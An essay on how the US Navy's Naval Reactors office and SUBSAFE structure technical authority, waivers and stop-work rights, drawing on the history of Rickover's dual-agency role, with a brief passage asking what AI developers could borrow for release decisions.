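# Naval Reactors: how the US nuclear navy's technical authority lasted, and what AI developers could take from it

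## What Naval Reactors is and what technical authority means

Naval Reactors is the United States government office responsible for every nuclear reactor in the US Navy. Hyman Rickover, then a Navy captain, founded it in the late 1940s, and almost from the beginning it belonged both to the Navy and to the civilian agency in charge of atomic energy. Its engineers design, approve and oversee the plants that power American submarines and aircraft carriers, from the first drawing to the disposal of the used fuel. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program consists of this office and the laboratories, shipyards, equipment makers, schools and crews whose nuclear work it directs. The office reports that it has never had a reactor accident. Because of that reported record, the American nuclear power industry borrowed from its practices after the Three Mile Island accident of 1979, and NASA did the same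 after losing the space shuttle Columbia in 2003.

### The reactor and its hazards

A ship's reactor produces heat by splitting uranium atoms in its core. The splitting atoms release neutrons, which split more atoms, and control rods keep this chain reaction steady by absorbing neutrons. Water under high pressure carries the heat from the core to a steam generator, where the heat passes through tube walls and boils a separate supply of water. The pressurized water returns to the core, and the steam spins turbines that propel the ship and make its electricity. None of this consumes air, so a submarine can stay submerged and run fast for as long as its crew has food.

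If the chain reaction speeds up too far, the core makes heat faster than the water can carry it off, which engineers call overpower. The water can also leak out or stop moving. This loss of cooling is dangerous even after the operators shut the reactor down, because the radioactive remains of the split atoms keep giving off heat. That heat starts at about 6 or 7 percent of full power and stays high enough to damage the fuel for hours. Damaged fuel releases radioactive material into the cooling water, and a further leak can carry it into the ship, the sea or a harbor with a city around it. Shutting down is usually the cautious step for a power station ashore, but a submarine that shuts down its reactor loses its main propulsion. A rule that stopped the plant at the first doubt would therefore create another hazard, because the crew may need that propulsion to get back to the surface.

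### The office today

Admiral William Houston is the director of Naval Reactors. The Navy had put him forward for an eight-year term, according to Defense Daily's *Houston Confirmed By Senate To Lead Naval Reactors*, and he took over on January 10, 2024. In the Navy, he heads a directorate of Naval Sea Systems Command (NAVSEA), which designs, buys and maintains the Navy's ships. In the Department of Energy, he is a deputy administrator of the National Nuclear Security Administration, which also looks after the country's nuclear weapons. Under this dual-agency structure, one person heads two offices in two departments, with separate legal powers, budgets and superiors. Houston was still in post at the end of July 2026, and the Navy does not appear to have named a successor since.

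Federal law gives the director responsibility for naval reactors over their whole life, which the office calls "cradle to grave". The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program (2025) lists research, design, construction, testing, operation, maintenance and final disposal, along with radiological controls and the selection, training and assignment of people. Houston (2026), the director, told a Senate subcommittee in *Statement of Admiral William Houston* that the Energy Department had just finished removing the land-based prototype in Idaho for the first nuclear submarine's reactor, and had returned the cleared ground to his office after more than 75 years. The director is also more closely involved in the work than most officials at his level. Houston told the senators that he personally interviews hundreds of officer candidates, as Rickover did, and that he led sea trials on two new submarines in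 2025.

The office itself is small and relies on companies that work under its direct supervision, its prime contractors. One of them, Fluor Marine Propulsion, has run the Naval Nuclear Laboratory since 2018, according to The Vanguard USA's *Navy adds $2.41B ceiling to Fluor naval reactor lab deal* (2026). The laboratory has four sites:

- Bettis, near Pittsburgh, which leads reactor plant design for the newest carriers
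- Knolls, near Schenectady in New York, which leads design for the newest submarines
- Kesselring, also in New York, which has a reactor for research and for training crews
- the Naval Reactors Facility in Idaho, which receives used fuel and examines it

The examinations in Idaho let engineers compare how a core behaved at sea with what its designers predicted, so the people who set the requirements also learn where they were wrong. The Department of Energy's *Powering the Navy* explains that a second prime contractor, Bechtel Plant Machinery, buys the major components from private manufacturers and controls their quality. At Kesselring, sailors and civilian laboratory staff work together to train new operators. Rabbipal (2026) reported in *Nuclear Power Training Unit Ballston Spa Conducts Change of Command* that the unit there had resumed teaching after a gap of seven and a half years and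 had since certified more than 200 operators.

In July 2026 Houston said the nuclear fleet had 11 aircraft carriers and 66 submarines, in a speech reported in EIN Presswire's *NNPTC holds Change of Command ceremony* (2026). The program had published the same totals for December 2024, listing 48 attack submarines, 14 that carry ballistic missiles and 4 that carry cruise missiles, though its own list by class adds up to 49 attack submarines. It was then operating 97 reactors, more than the number of ships, partly because each carrier has two. It had accumulated over 7,600 reactor-years (one reactor-year is one reactor operating for one year).

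Naval Reactors has more work coming. The first Columbia-class submarine is under construction, with a reactor core meant to last the life of the ship. The class will carry the submarine-based part of the nuclear deterrent for the next generation. The Navy may also build a nuclear-powered battleship. In 2026, legislators worried about how that would affect a reactor industry with a single supplier, BWXT, according to TWZ's *Legislators Demand Navy Prove Trump Class Battleships Won’t Sink U.S. Nuclear Shipbuilding*. Technical authority has to withstand this kind of pressure to deliver more plants on time.

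### Three jobs that people confuse

Building a ship involves three jobs: delivering it, deciding what counts as a sound ship, and checking that the builders did what they agreed to do. In a small organization, one person may do all three without anyone noticing that they are different jobs. The clearest account of how the Navy separates them comes from Naval Reactors' neighboring program, SUBSAFE, which certifies submarines against flooding and loss of depth control. The Navy created SUBSAFE in 1963 after the submarine USS Thresher sank with everyone aboard. Sullivan (2003), in *Statement of Rear Admiral Paul E. Sullivan*, described the program's organization to a congressional committee when he was NAVSEA's chief of ship design and engineering.

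The program manager is responsible for delivery, which means finishing a project on time and within budget. Sullivan's program managers oversaw cost, schedule and performance, and had to make sure their ships met the technical requirements. They did not write those requirements and could not relax them. A single officer, Vice Admiral Robert Gaucher, now heads delivery for all Navy submarines. In November 2026 he still called it difficult to deliver the first Columbia on time in 2028, though he was more hopeful than before, according to Defense Daily's *Delivering First Columbia-class Sub By 2028 Still Hard But More Achievable*.

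Technical authority is the power to set technical requirements, to grant or refuse exceptions to them, and to decide whether a product meets them. In SUBSAFE, named individuals hold this power. NAVSEA gives an expert in a defined subject a warrant, which is a formal grant of authority, and that person sets the standards in the subject and answers for the decisions. When a part doesn't meet a standard, the warrant holder has to identify the risk and approve or refuse the departure. Sullivan said the Navy treated such approvals as exceptions. NASA staff who compared their agency with the Navy also listed the Navy's sparing use of waivers among the main attributes of the submarine program (NASA 2002).

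In SUBSAFE, a separate Submarine Safety and Quality Assurance Office checks compliance. Its auditors examine each submarine's records before it goes to sea, and they also audit the yards and engineering offices, including NAVSEA's headquarters. They look for what the Navy calls objective quality evidence, such as signed weld forms, test results and approved waivers. A submarine can't be certified without these records, even if the welding was done well.

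The power to grant or refuse exceptions is the most important part of technical authority and the easiest to overlook. If a project's own manager can waive a requirement, it is only advice. In a 2003 discussion of whether the Department of Energy could safely streamline its management, a speaker described one school of thought, which held that an organization doing dangerous work can let its local units control daily operations, provided that an independent engineering body controls the safety specifications and waivers. The speaker noted that the Naval Reactors representative had made much the same point.

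### Who may accept the valve

Suppose a shipyard finishing a submarine finds that one valve has a wall slightly thinner than the drawing allows. A replacement will take four months. Based on their calculations, the yard's engineers believe the valve will hold, and they may well be right.

If the program manager has the last word, he can ask for engineering advice, weigh it and accept the valve. Even a careful manager might do this, because the four months are certain and will appear in his record, while a failure is improbable and would most likely happen years after he has moved to another post. He will usually be right to accept a single thin wall. But he will face dozens of such choices, each reasonable on its own, and no one is responsible for judging their combined effect.

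Under SUBSAFE, if the valve keeps seawater out of the hull, the yard must ask the person who holds the warrant for that kind of equipment for approval to install it. She discusses the request with the program manager and the audit office before deciding. If she refuses, the program manager can wait for the new valve or come back with better evidence, but he cannot sail with the old one installed. The auditors check that the measurement, the request and her answer are on file, but they don't judge how thin a valve wall may be. They are also the most likely to catch a yard that installed the valve without asking.

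Sullivan explained that the head of submarine acquisition, whose job is to deliver the ships, signs the final certificate for a new submarine's sea trials. He receives the file only after the technical authority and the audit office have approved it, so either of them can keep the ship in port by withholding approval. This power to stop a design, a test or an operation on technical grounds is called a technical veto. It is narrower than technical authority. For example, a committee that can block a launch but takes its standards and data from the project's own engineers has a veto but very little basis for using it.

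If the valve is instead in the reactor's cooling system, a few compartments aft, Naval Reactors makes the decision. It wrote the specification, supervised the purchase of the valve and trained the sailors who will operate it. Gaucher cannot accept the valve on the office's behalf. So far this resembles SUBSAFE, with an engineer who has more authority. But Naval Reactors also has to deliver the reactor plant, so it has its own cost and schedule to manage. Houston's statement to the Senate is largely a request for money, with assurances about the cost and schedule of a large building project in Idaho. The office is independent of the people who deliver the ship, but within it the same engineers are responsible for the plant's safety, cost and schedule.

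Rickover held the people who did the work responsible for safety (line responsibility). He opposed a separate safety department because he thought it would only give them someone to leave safety to. In its 2003 testimony, which SpaceRef published, the office described a culture of safety "in the mainstream". The argument for this is that an engineer who will have to deal with the consequences of both a delay and a failure has reason to judge a valve honestly. But nobody inside the office is independent of its budget, and SUBSAFE's designers evidently preferred to have someone who was. Copying "the Navy model" can therefore mean making the people who do the work responsible for safety, as Naval Reactors does, or also involving someone independent of the budget, as SUBSAFE does.

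### How independent, and of whom

Independent technical authority is technical authority held by people who do not answer to the managers responsible for cost and schedule. It comes in degrees, and a useful measure is how far up the hierarchy the two sides first share a boss. Sullivan's three groups were independent of one another, but all three belonged to NAVSEA's headquarters. The director of Naval Reactors has one superior in the Navy and another in the Department of Energy, and the only person above both departments is the President.

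Events in 2026 have given the difference more practical importance. On August 6, Vice Admiral James Downey gave up both command of NAVSEA and a second post in charge of industrial operations, and a different officer took over each job, according to Seapower's *Small Relieves Downey as Commander Naval Sea Systems Command* (2026). A week later, President Trump ordered a review of NAVSEA in a memorandum, the White House's *Rebuilding the United States Navy and America’s Shipbuilding Industrial Base* (2026). He wants NAVSEA's leaders judged by how fast they deliver vessels and systems, and he wants an end to "competing priorities among different NAVSEA components". He allowed 120 days, so the review is due around December 11, 2026.

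Some of those competing priorities are surely waste. In the memorandum, Trump criticizes overly complex designs and endless design changes, and the Navy's recent shipbuilding gives that criticism plenty of support. But a warrant holder who refuses to approve a valve is also a component with a competing priority, and if NAVSEA applied the new measure to her superiors, her refusals would count against them. Trump did not mention Naval Reactors, and he left untouched any authority that the law already grants to a department or its head. That protects the director's powers, but it gives much less protection to an engineering office that exists by NAVSEA's own internal arrangement.

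### The two questions

In the 2003 testimony, Naval Reactors' representative attributed its lasting record to four values that Rickover had established: people, formality and discipline, technical excellence, and responsibility. That may be right, but the office was explaining its own success, and most organizations would claim the same values. The record could also be due to the office's legal powers, which few engineers have, its control over the training of every operator, or its more than 75 years of work on one kind of machine. These advantages arrived together, so we can't tell from the record alone which of them mattered. Attempts to copy the office are more informative because each imitator adopted only some of its features.

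The second question is what a private AI developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, could copy. Such a company faces its own version of the valve problem. Suppose its rules say that a model must score below a certain level on a test of dangerous capabilities before release, and a new model scores slightly above that level when a competitor is about to launch. Somebody will decide whether the result is close enough, and the company can choose whether that person is also responsible for the launch date. It can also issue warrants and hire auditors. But it cannot easily give its safety office a superior outside the company, or a legal basis that the company's leaders can't withdraw. It is also hard to know what score the rules should require. The Navy seldom has this difficulty with valves, because engineers know fairly well how thick the wall should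 be.

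## How Rickover came to hold office in two agencies

At first, Rickover answered only to the Navy, and no law backed his authority. In June 1946 he was a 46-year-old captain who did not expect to make admiral. The Bureau of Ships, which then designed and bought the Navy's vessels, sent him to Oak Ridge, Tennessee, to learn about reactors from the Manhattan Project, the Army's program to build the atomic bomb. Hewlett and Duncan (1974) tell the story in *Nuclear Navy*, using the government's files. Rickover urged the two official historians to write the book, and they agreed on condition that his staff would check the manuscript only for secrets and factual errors.

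Admiral Earle Mills, who soon became the bureau's chief, chose Rickover knowing that many of his colleagues would object. During the war Rickover had run the bureau's electrical section, where he kept design at headquarters and supervised manufacturers closely. Most other sections had handed design to officers in the field and managed contracts instead. Rickover's critics expected him to push nuclear power at the expense of everything else, so Mills did not give him authority over the small Navy group at Oak Ridge. Rickover soon got that authority from the Army instead. He persuaded his Army superiors to let him write the fitness reports on which the younger officers' promotions depended.

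He made the group cover every course and lecture at the laboratory and write up what they learned. In November 1946 he estimated that a shipboard reactor plant would take five to eight years. By the following summer he estimated that the country had at most 75 trained nuclear engineers, a fifth of them from the Navy's Oak Ridge program. This scarcity gave him more influence than his rank alone would have. Mills had formally assigned nuclear matters to two other captains, Armand Morgan and Albert Mumma. But when the bureau had to discuss a naval reactor with General Electric in 1947, only Rickover's group could judge the company's proposals, and Mills let them open the talks.

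In August 1947 Rickover asked Mills to establish the group as an office within the bureau. Mills did not reply. The dual-agency structure began as Rickover's second choice, which he suggested a week later. Under it, the group's members would work part-time for the bureau and part-time for the new civilian agency in charge of atomic energy. Mills instead scattered them among several offices and kept Rickover as an assistant with no staff.

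### Why each agency needed a reactor office

The civilian agency was the Atomic Energy Commission, which Congress had created in 1946 to take atomic energy out of military hands. It had exclusive authority over nuclear research and development. *SSN-571 Nautilus*, a history of the first nuclear submarine, explains that the Bureau of Ships could build submarines but could not get reactors for them without the Commission.

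The Commission knew little about ships. Physicists dominated its reactor planning, and it cared most about producing plutonium for weapons. A submarine reactor had to fit inside a hull and run for long periods at sea, where the crew would have to repair it. Laboratory scientists had spent their careers on equipment that needed other qualities, such as precise measurement and flexible controls. Someone at the Commission had to supervise the reactor, someone at the bureau had to supervise the ship, and every engineering decision either of them made affected the other's work.

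Rickover used this to argue for a joint office. He and a younger officer, Raymond Dick, first drafted a memorandum declaring a military need for a nuclear submarine. Admiral Chester Nimitz, the Navy's senior officer, signed it on December 5, 1947. The Secretary of the Navy then signed further memoranda asking the bureau to work out an arrangement with the Commission. On January 20, 1948, Mills sent the Commission a proposal for a single group that would belong to both agencies. Rickover had drafted it with Louis Roddis, another of the Oak Ridge officers, who pointed out that a dual organization had already worked well in the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. Rickover also saw that if one agency failed to support him, he could put pressure on it through the other.

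The Commission's scientific advisers, led by James Conant and Robert Oppenheimer, rejected the plan. The Commission had not yet organized its own reactor work, and the advisers could foresee an aggressive Navy group expanding to fill the gap. In March, James Fisk, the Commission's director of research, told Mills that a dual organization was out of the question. Mills gave way and agreed that the Commission's Argonne laboratory, near Chicago, would control the research. Rickover could not openly oppose an agreement his own chief had negotiated, so he did nothing to carry it out.

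Mills lost patience as weeks passed without progress. On April 2, he told a symposium on undersea warfare, with most of the commissioners in the audience, that less than 1 percent of the work needed to design a nuclear submarine had been done. In July he appointed Rickover as his liaison with the Commission, and on August 4 he created a nuclear power branch in the bureau, Code 390, for Rickover to run. Meanwhile, the Commission had refused to let General Electric start on a submarine reactor. Rickover drafted a reply for Mills threatening that the Navy would hire contractors on its own. Within 48 hours he got the Secretary of the Navy to sign a covering letter to the Secretary of Defense.

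Donald Carpenter, a businessman who chaired the committee linking the Commission with the armed services, negotiated a compromise in which the Commission would bring industry into the project at once and the Navy would stop threatening to act alone. Westinghouse signed a contract in December 1948. In January 1949 the Commission chose the physicist Lawrence Hafstad to direct a new division of reactor development, and Rickover's group became its naval reactors branch. According to an account published by CSBA, a defense think tank in Washington, Rickover's orders assigned him to the new division, with "additional duty" at the bureau.

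That account also overstates the Navy's role when it says the Navy forced the Commission to create the division. Hewlett and Duncan show that the Commission's staff had been planning a reorganization since the spring, under criticism from its own advisers as well as from Carpenter's committee. The Commission then took months to find a director, because its first choice declined and nobody from industry would take the job. Rickover pushed hard for a place in the Commission, but others had already begun building the division he joined.

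### Two budgets and two chains of command

Rickover now reported through the bureau to the Secretary of the Navy, and through Hafstad to the commissioners. If the Navy was slow to do something he wanted, he could use his Commission position to draft a letter for Hafstad to sign, asking the Navy to act. Once Hafstad signed it, Rickover could return to his Navy desk and draft Mills's approval. He needed both signatures, and Hewlett and Duncan report that getting them often took weeks of persuasion, though people often tell the story as if Rickover simply wrote letters to himself and answered them. He could still decide what question his superiors faced and give them a ready answer. He also knew what each agency was planning, and it would have been almost impossible for either to act without his knowledge.

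Having two sources of money helped in a similar way. The Commission paid Westinghouse to develop the reactor, at an estimated cost of $2.4 million in the first full year and a fee of $121,570. The Navy had given General Electric more than $2 million over two years to study how liquid metal could carry heat out of a reactor. In August 1949 General Electric agreed to transfer that study to its Knolls laboratory, which worked for the Commission. The move brought the study under a Commission contract, and so under Rickover, and put it beyond the reach of the bureau's ship designers, some of whom had opposed him since 1946.

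Rickover defended his share of the Commission's budget by refusing to compromise. He said that when officials spread a cut across the reactor division, everybody was supposed to be reasonable and absorb part of the loss. He asked whether anybody would then say, "Let's talk to Rickover, he'll be reasonable?" Tamny quotes the remark in an admiring review of a recent biography.

Rickover used both positions at once in a dispute in 1950. The Commission was opening a reactor test station in the Idaho desert, and Westinghouse was to build the Navy's prototype there. Leonard Johnston, the station's manager, wanted to control all construction, materials and hiring on the site. Rickover objected that he could not hold Westinghouse responsible for the plant if Johnston's staff ran the building contracts. After two months they were still deadlocked.

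Rickover warned Hafstad that, under Johnston's plan, their own division would take over a responsibility that the Commission had given to Westinghouse. Then, speaking as a naval officer, he threatened to take the prototype to another site. The move would almost certainly have wrecked his schedule, but the threat implied that he would appeal to the commissioners, and nobody on their staff wanted that. The settlement made Johnston the Commission's representative for the prototype and had Lawton Geiger, the Commission's manager in Pittsburgh, represent Johnston. Geiger was loyal to Rickover, so Rickover kept control even though Johnston had the title.

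The same structure could have severely hampered a less skillful officer, because either of his two superiors could have refused him. Hewlett and Duncan attribute Rickover's independence to his avoiding routine and acting for whichever agency suited the situation.

### Congress

Rickover's third source of support was the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, a group of senators and representatives who oversaw the Commission. In March 1950 the Commission declined to build a civilian power reactor at General Electric, which freed engineers for the submarine. Some members of the committee had regarded that reactor as the country's best chance of nuclear electricity in the 1950s. Four days later, Rickover met the chairman, Senator Brien McMahon, and assured him that the change would not slow the production of nuclear weapons. McMahon then began advocating for the nuclear submarine. Hewlett and Duncan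 date Rickover's long alliance with the committee from this meeting.

In 1953 Congress saved Rickover's career. A Navy captain who failed to win promotion had to retire after thirty years of service, and Rickover was nearing that limit. Edward Beach, a submarine officer, described what happened in his foreword to a second official history, Duncan's *Rickover and the Nuclear Navy* (1990). According to Beach, Rickover's fellow engineering officers hoped to get rid of him by passing him over. The Senate normally approved the Navy's list of new admirals as a formality, but this time it held up the whole list, while newspapers protested Rickover's omission. Robert Anderson, the Secretary of the Navy, ended the impasse by ordering a special selection board, which promoted him.

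Beach admitted that vindictiveness had sometimes influenced promotions, but he said that 95 percent of captains had to retire because there were so few places for admirals. Being passed over was therefore normal, even for a good officer, and he knew of no other case in which outsiders had overturned it. Beach was not a detached witness, since he had helped Rickover get the 1947 memorandum to Nimitz. Yet he called Congress "the real source" of Rickover's power, and he described Rickover deferring to its members while humiliating subordinates, contractors and young officers who came to him for interviews.

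Norman Polmar and Thomas Allen, who wrote a much more critical biography in 1982, broadly agree with Beach on this point. In both the official account and the critical one, politicians pushed through a promotion that the Navy's ordinary process had not produced. The New York Review of Books quotes Polmar and Allen's statement that Congressman Sidney Yates "would help to make Captain Rickover an admiral". Yates sat in the House of Representatives, which does not vote on promotions, so he can only have helped by persuading others. The reviewer considered the biography skillful, though petty in places.

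After Rickover passed the normal retirement age in the early 1960s, the government kept extending his service, usually for two years at a time, until he was 82. These extensions protected him but gave his office no lasting security, because each applied only to him. Beach also accused him of eliminating every likely successor as soon as one appeared. In 1982, when he left, a presidential order finally gave his successors a fixed term.

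### The prototype and the laboratories

Rickover first used his position to force a choice of reactor. Water, gas or liquid metal could carry heat from the core. Argonne planned to compare all three until September 1949 and to begin designing a prototype late in 1950. Rickover thought scientists could happily go on comparing designs for years. He asked the laboratory which it would choose if it had to decide at once, and on March 21, 1949, its director, Walter Zinn, answered that water was the most promising. Rickover then committed Argonne and Westinghouse to water. This was a considerable risk, because the experts wanted more time and he had no other company ready to start again if water turned out to be the wrong choice.

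The prototype, called Mark I, was a complete propulsion plant on land, and Westinghouse had to design it to the Navy's specifications for a submarine. A group at General Electric had suggested spending almost a decade and $54 million on development, with an experimental plant aboard a surface ship. Rickover instead had Mark I built only slightly ahead of the submarine that would use its design, so a bad failure of the prototype would have left the Navy with a hull and no engine. The Navy laid the keel of USS Nautilus in Connecticut in June 1952, and Mark I first ran in Idaho in 1953.

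Mark I, the plant ashore, had only a short lead over the ship, but that was enough to let the engineers change its control rods before anyone depended on them at sea. Late in 1952, with Mark I almost finished, they replaced the cadmium planned for the rods with hafnium, which absorbs neutrons very well. The hafnium was left over from purifying zirconium, the metal they wanted to encase the uranium fuel in because it resists hot water and, once purified, absorbs few neutrons. Nautilus left for its first sea trials on January 17, 1955, and signaled that it was under way on nuclear power. Its captain, Eugene Wilkinson, was one of the officers who had trained at Argonne.

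Rickover had the most control at Bettis, the laboratory Westinghouse built for the project. Gwilym Price, the company's president, had set up a separate division that did no other work. Its contract was deliberately vague, calling for "partnership and friendly cooperation", because nobody could yet list the work to be done. Rickover believed that how he enforced a contract mattered much more than its wording. He stationed representatives in the laboratory, sent engineers to question its staff and inspected it himself. In September 1949 he complained to a senior vice-president that Charles Weaver, who ran the division, planned to spend about twice as much on research as on engineering and had no real schedule.

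This pressure also caused problems. In June 1951, with the work falling behind, three engineers from Rickover's side and three from Bettis met in a conference room to find out why. They needed ten days to get past their mutual distrust. Eventually they agreed to abandon an unworkable mechanism for moving the control rods in groups. They also found that Rickover's staff treated nearly every problem as an emergency, and that Weaver responded to their calls by pulling his best people off their regular work, sometimes for days. Rickover's engineers were not supposed to give contractors direct orders, but a pointed enough question could have the same effect.

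General Electric resisted for much longer. The Commission needed the company to run its plutonium factory at Hanford, and the company had its own plans for civilian power, so Rickover had less to threaten it with. Ralph Cordiner, its president, regarded him as one customer among many. When General Electric reorganized its Knolls laboratory in 1951, it gave Rickover two days' notice. Early in 1952 his staff tried the kind of meeting that had worked at Bettis, but both sides gave up after a few sessions. The laboratory's sodium-cooled reactor eventually powered a later submarine, USS Seawolf. Rickover's office in Washington had the same formal powers over the submarine work at both laboratories, but only the company that had committed itself to the project cooperated promptly.

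### Design and circumstance

Nobody planned the whole arrangement. Hewlett and Duncan doubt that any of the leaders of 1949 would have chosen it freely, since the law and practical limits had forced it on them. Congress wanted civilian control of atomic energy and did not intend to give a naval captain two offices. Although others had divided the powers, Rickover found a way to work on both sides. He proposed a dual arrangement twice before he got it, and he understood its uses better than his superiors did.

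According to Hewlett and Duncan, no responsible officer really opposed nuclear propulsion, but few thought it urgent. The files suggest the same, although later accounts, including Beach's foreword, describe Rickover as winning against the opposition of the Navy and nearly everyone else in authority. Mills hesitated for two years, but he also sent Rickover to Oak Ridge, fought the Commission on the project's behalf and gave him an office. Rickover's skill with letters would have achieved little without Mills's support.

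Rickover benefited from working on a new technology, because hardly any of his superiors knew enough about reactors to overrule him. The Cold War also helped him. In April 1948 Nimitz's office warned that the Soviet Union had more than five times as many submarines as Germany had at the start of the Second World War. Zinn reportedly still ranked the Navy reactor last among his priorities in the autumn of 1949. After President Truman announced the first Soviet nuclear test that September, Zinn agreed that the Navy reactor should come first among the Commission's reactors, although he said he had never seen a reasoned explanation of how the Navy would use the submarine.

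Rickover also had no American competitor. The Air Force wanted a reactor for aircraft, but the technical problems looked overwhelming. His suppliers did compete with each other, which helped him. Price committed Westinghouse partly because he feared that General Electric was already ahead. Rickover was impatient for a submarine, but Beach recalled that he was willing to rip out finished work on the mere suspicion of a fault. The repair might take weeks and a good deal of money, but no other American builder could launch a nuclear submarine first in that time.

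## How a technical decision is made, disputed and stopped

When the Navy was building its first nuclear submarine, Rickover could order suspect work ripped out himself. By 2003 Naval Reactors was responsible for 103 reactors, and no director could follow every change to all of them. The office had turned Rickover's habits into a procedure in which engineers propose a change in writing, other engineers agree or object, and the director settles any disagreements they can't resolve. NASA (2003) described this procedure in a July progress report on an exchange with the Navy, which began in August 2002 so that each organization could study how the other kept dangerous machines safe.

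NASA's staff learned about Naval Reactors mainly from the office's own staff, at five meetings between October 2002 and June 2003. Storm Kauffman, who headed the office's reactor safety section, signed the factual chapters to confirm their accuracy. The chapters are therefore good evidence of what the rules were, but weaker evidence of how well people followed them. They also describe the office as it was in 2003, and nobody seems to have published an equally detailed account of the decision procedure since. The Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program's 2025 overview still described a small headquarters staff controlling everything centrally.

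### A valve change from proposal to decision

Suppose the thin-walled valve from the earlier example is in the reactor's cooling system. Engineers at the Bettis laboratory conclude that the drawing requires more metal than the valve needs, and they want to reduce the required thickness for every valve of that type. The case is invented, but the steps are the ones NASA recorded.

Headquarters wants Bettis to reach its own judgment first, so the laboratory's engineers may not ask in advance which answer headquarters would accept. The laboratory's experts in each related subject review the proposal. Suppose a materials engineer objects that the calculation relies on a rate of wear measured in a different valve, where the water moves more slowly, and her colleagues are not persuaded. They can still send the proposal, but they must include her objection and their reasons for not following it.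 Because the objection concerns reactor safety, they must also discuss it with the laboratory's general manager.

In Washington, the recommendation goes to the cognizant engineer, who is responsible for that type of equipment. He asks other groups for comments, consults senior colleagues and often goes back to Bettis several times with questions. Then he decides whether headquarters should approve the change, approve it with comments or refuse it, and writes the reply. In 2003 he could not do this by email, and a telephone conversation had no official standing until somebody wrote it down. Urgent equipment faults went through a special process that still required a written record and all the necessary reviews.

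His letter is still only a proposal. He circulates it inside headquarters for concurrence, the written agreement of every affected technical section. He makes one list of people who must agree and another of people who only receive a copy. For the valve, the first list might include the sections for fluid systems, materials and reactor safety, and the project officer for the affected ships. The office gives its sections overlapping responsibilities so that several people look at the same part from different points of view. Anyone who receives a copy can ask the author to add a section he has forgotten to the first list.

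A pink copy of the letter goes to the director at the same time, before the staff have agreed among themselves. If he questions the letter, it goes on hold until the author, usually with his section head, has cleared it with him. The director can also bring in specialists from other subjects. He could hardly study every pink copy, but an engineer who knows the director may read his letter has a good reason to write it carefully.

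Each reviewer has to judge whether the change is satisfactory in her own subject and whether it is suitable overall. A reviewer from the materials section therefore can't sign if she thinks the change is a mistake, even if the metal is adequate. If she and the author disagree, they try to settle it themselves, and then their section heads may try. If that fails, she writes a dissent. The director hears about the dissent and the proposed letter together, and he either orders more work or decides.

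Suppose he orders a wear test, and the results persuade everyone to allow the thinner wall only where the water moves slowly. The author must then point out the change to everyone who has already agreed, or circulate the letter again with a new pink copy. Even after headquarters issues the letter, the office expects the laboratories and shipyards to object if they find a technical fault in it. If the change substantially affected how sailors use the valve, a section that included recent operators would also have to agree.

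This takes time, and it makes leaving the design alone the easiest choice. That suits the office's designers, who avoid departing from earlier plants unless they see a clear benefit. The machinery also allows this approach. NASA observed that naval reactors have large safety margins and respond slowly when something fails, whereas a failure on the space shuttle could quickly lead to disaster. An organization that redesigned its product every few months would find it much harder to collect this many signatures.

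In 2003, a Bechtel subsidiary ran Bettis and a Lockheed Martin subsidiary ran Knolls, and headquarters sometimes had one laboratory check the other's calculations in depth. Fluor now runs both laboratories. Knolls engineers may still criticize a Bettis valve freely, but they work for the same company as the people they criticize, so headquarters probably gets a less independent second opinion.

### Who can stop the work

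Once headquarters has approved the valve, the shipyard installs it in a new submarine and tests the plant in seven phases, starting with a visual check and ending with a trial at sea. In the fifth phase, the crew makes the reactor critical for the first time, meaning that it sustains a chain reaction. Before the crew can do this, a team from headquarters examines their knowledge, and the director must personally give permission.

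A veto makes sense here because a core that has not yet run gives off almost no heat, so the Navy can postpone the test without having to cool the fuel.

Before events like this one, auditors pick some critical components and trace their history. For the valve, they would want to know who installed it, who inspected the work, whether those people were qualified, and where the metal came from. After a refueling, reviewers check the same kind of evidence before the crew can run the reactor. They may accept a discrepancy and leave it open, but they have to do so knowingly.

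A joint test group controls the tests at the shipyard. It has members from four organizations:

- the shipyard, whose chief test engineer is the chairman
- the local Naval Reactors field office
- the submarine's crew
- the laboratory that designed the plant

The group approves the test documents and accepts the results. Its decisions must be unanimous, so the chairman, who comes from the shipyard, can't outvote the sailor who will live with the plant, even though the shipyard probably has the strongest interest in finishing on time. Any member, or anyone a member's organization assigns to monitor the plant, can stop an operation at any time if the plant is unsafe or might become so. The engineer running the test on each shift must stop it if a problem could make the plant unsafe, and must ask the ship's watch officer to put the plant in a safe condition. After a test is stopped, the whole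 group has to approve what happens next.

The office stations its own field representatives at the sites it supervises. In 2003 it had about 70 at each laboratory and between 6 and 20 at each shipyard. At the shipyards they usually arrived unannounced, on any of the three daily shifts, and they could stop an unsafe operation. For ordinary problems they wrote a deficiency report, and the manager had a week to say what he would do about it. The representatives worked for headquarters, so a shipyard manager could not order them to be more lenient. In slides for a public hearing in September 2003, the Naval Nuclear Propulsion Program listed "immediate identification of concerns" as a benefit of having the field offices report to the director.

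*Occupational Safety, Health, and Occupational Medicine Report* (Mueller, Gang and Petit, 2026) describes a broader right to stop work at the laboratories and training sites. Before high-risk work such as certain electrical jobs, the workers sign the plan to show that they think it is safe, and any employee can stop the work over a safety concern. Employees can also report concerns anonymously, or bypass their managers and go to the field office. The report, which Houston approved, is about ordinary workplace injuries and does not cover reactor design decisions, but it confirms that the field offices still report directly to headquarters.

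### The safety section has no special veto

The head of reactor safety has no special veto. NASA called his section "one of many equals". If the author of a letter sees that it affects safety, he must involve the section, but sending an information copy can be enough. A dispute over safety goes through the same steps as any other technical dispute and ends with the director.

When the section is on the list of those who must agree to a letter, it can still withhold its agreement, and the letter can't go out until somebody satisfies it or the director rules. But the sections for valves and materials have the same power.

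The safety section analyzes the worst failures engineers can foresee, including overpower and loss of cooling. It also keeps up with safety problems at civilian reactors. Its head manages no equipment, so he is under less pressure than the other section heads to relax a technical requirement to save money.

The arrangement follows from Rickover's principle of line responsibility, under which the valve engineer remains responsible for safety even after the safety section has signed. The laboratories follow the same principle. Their independent safety committees comment on proposals but can't approve or reject them, and the general manager settles any disagreement. Kauffman said at the September hearing that contractors should keep the work safe as if headquarters weren't there, but that headquarters remains fully responsible.

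This works only if ordinary engineers understand the hazard. The valve engineer has to notice that a thinner wall raises a safety question, or he may never send the letter to the safety section. The office tries to prevent that by training all its engineers in reactors and by showing each letter to several sections. If most of the staff knew little about the hazard, a safety section without a veto would be easy to ignore.

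The director who would rule on a dissent about the valve also has to deliver the plant. NASA therefore gave the office too much credit when it said that the office protected safety from budget and schedule pressure by managing its own projects.

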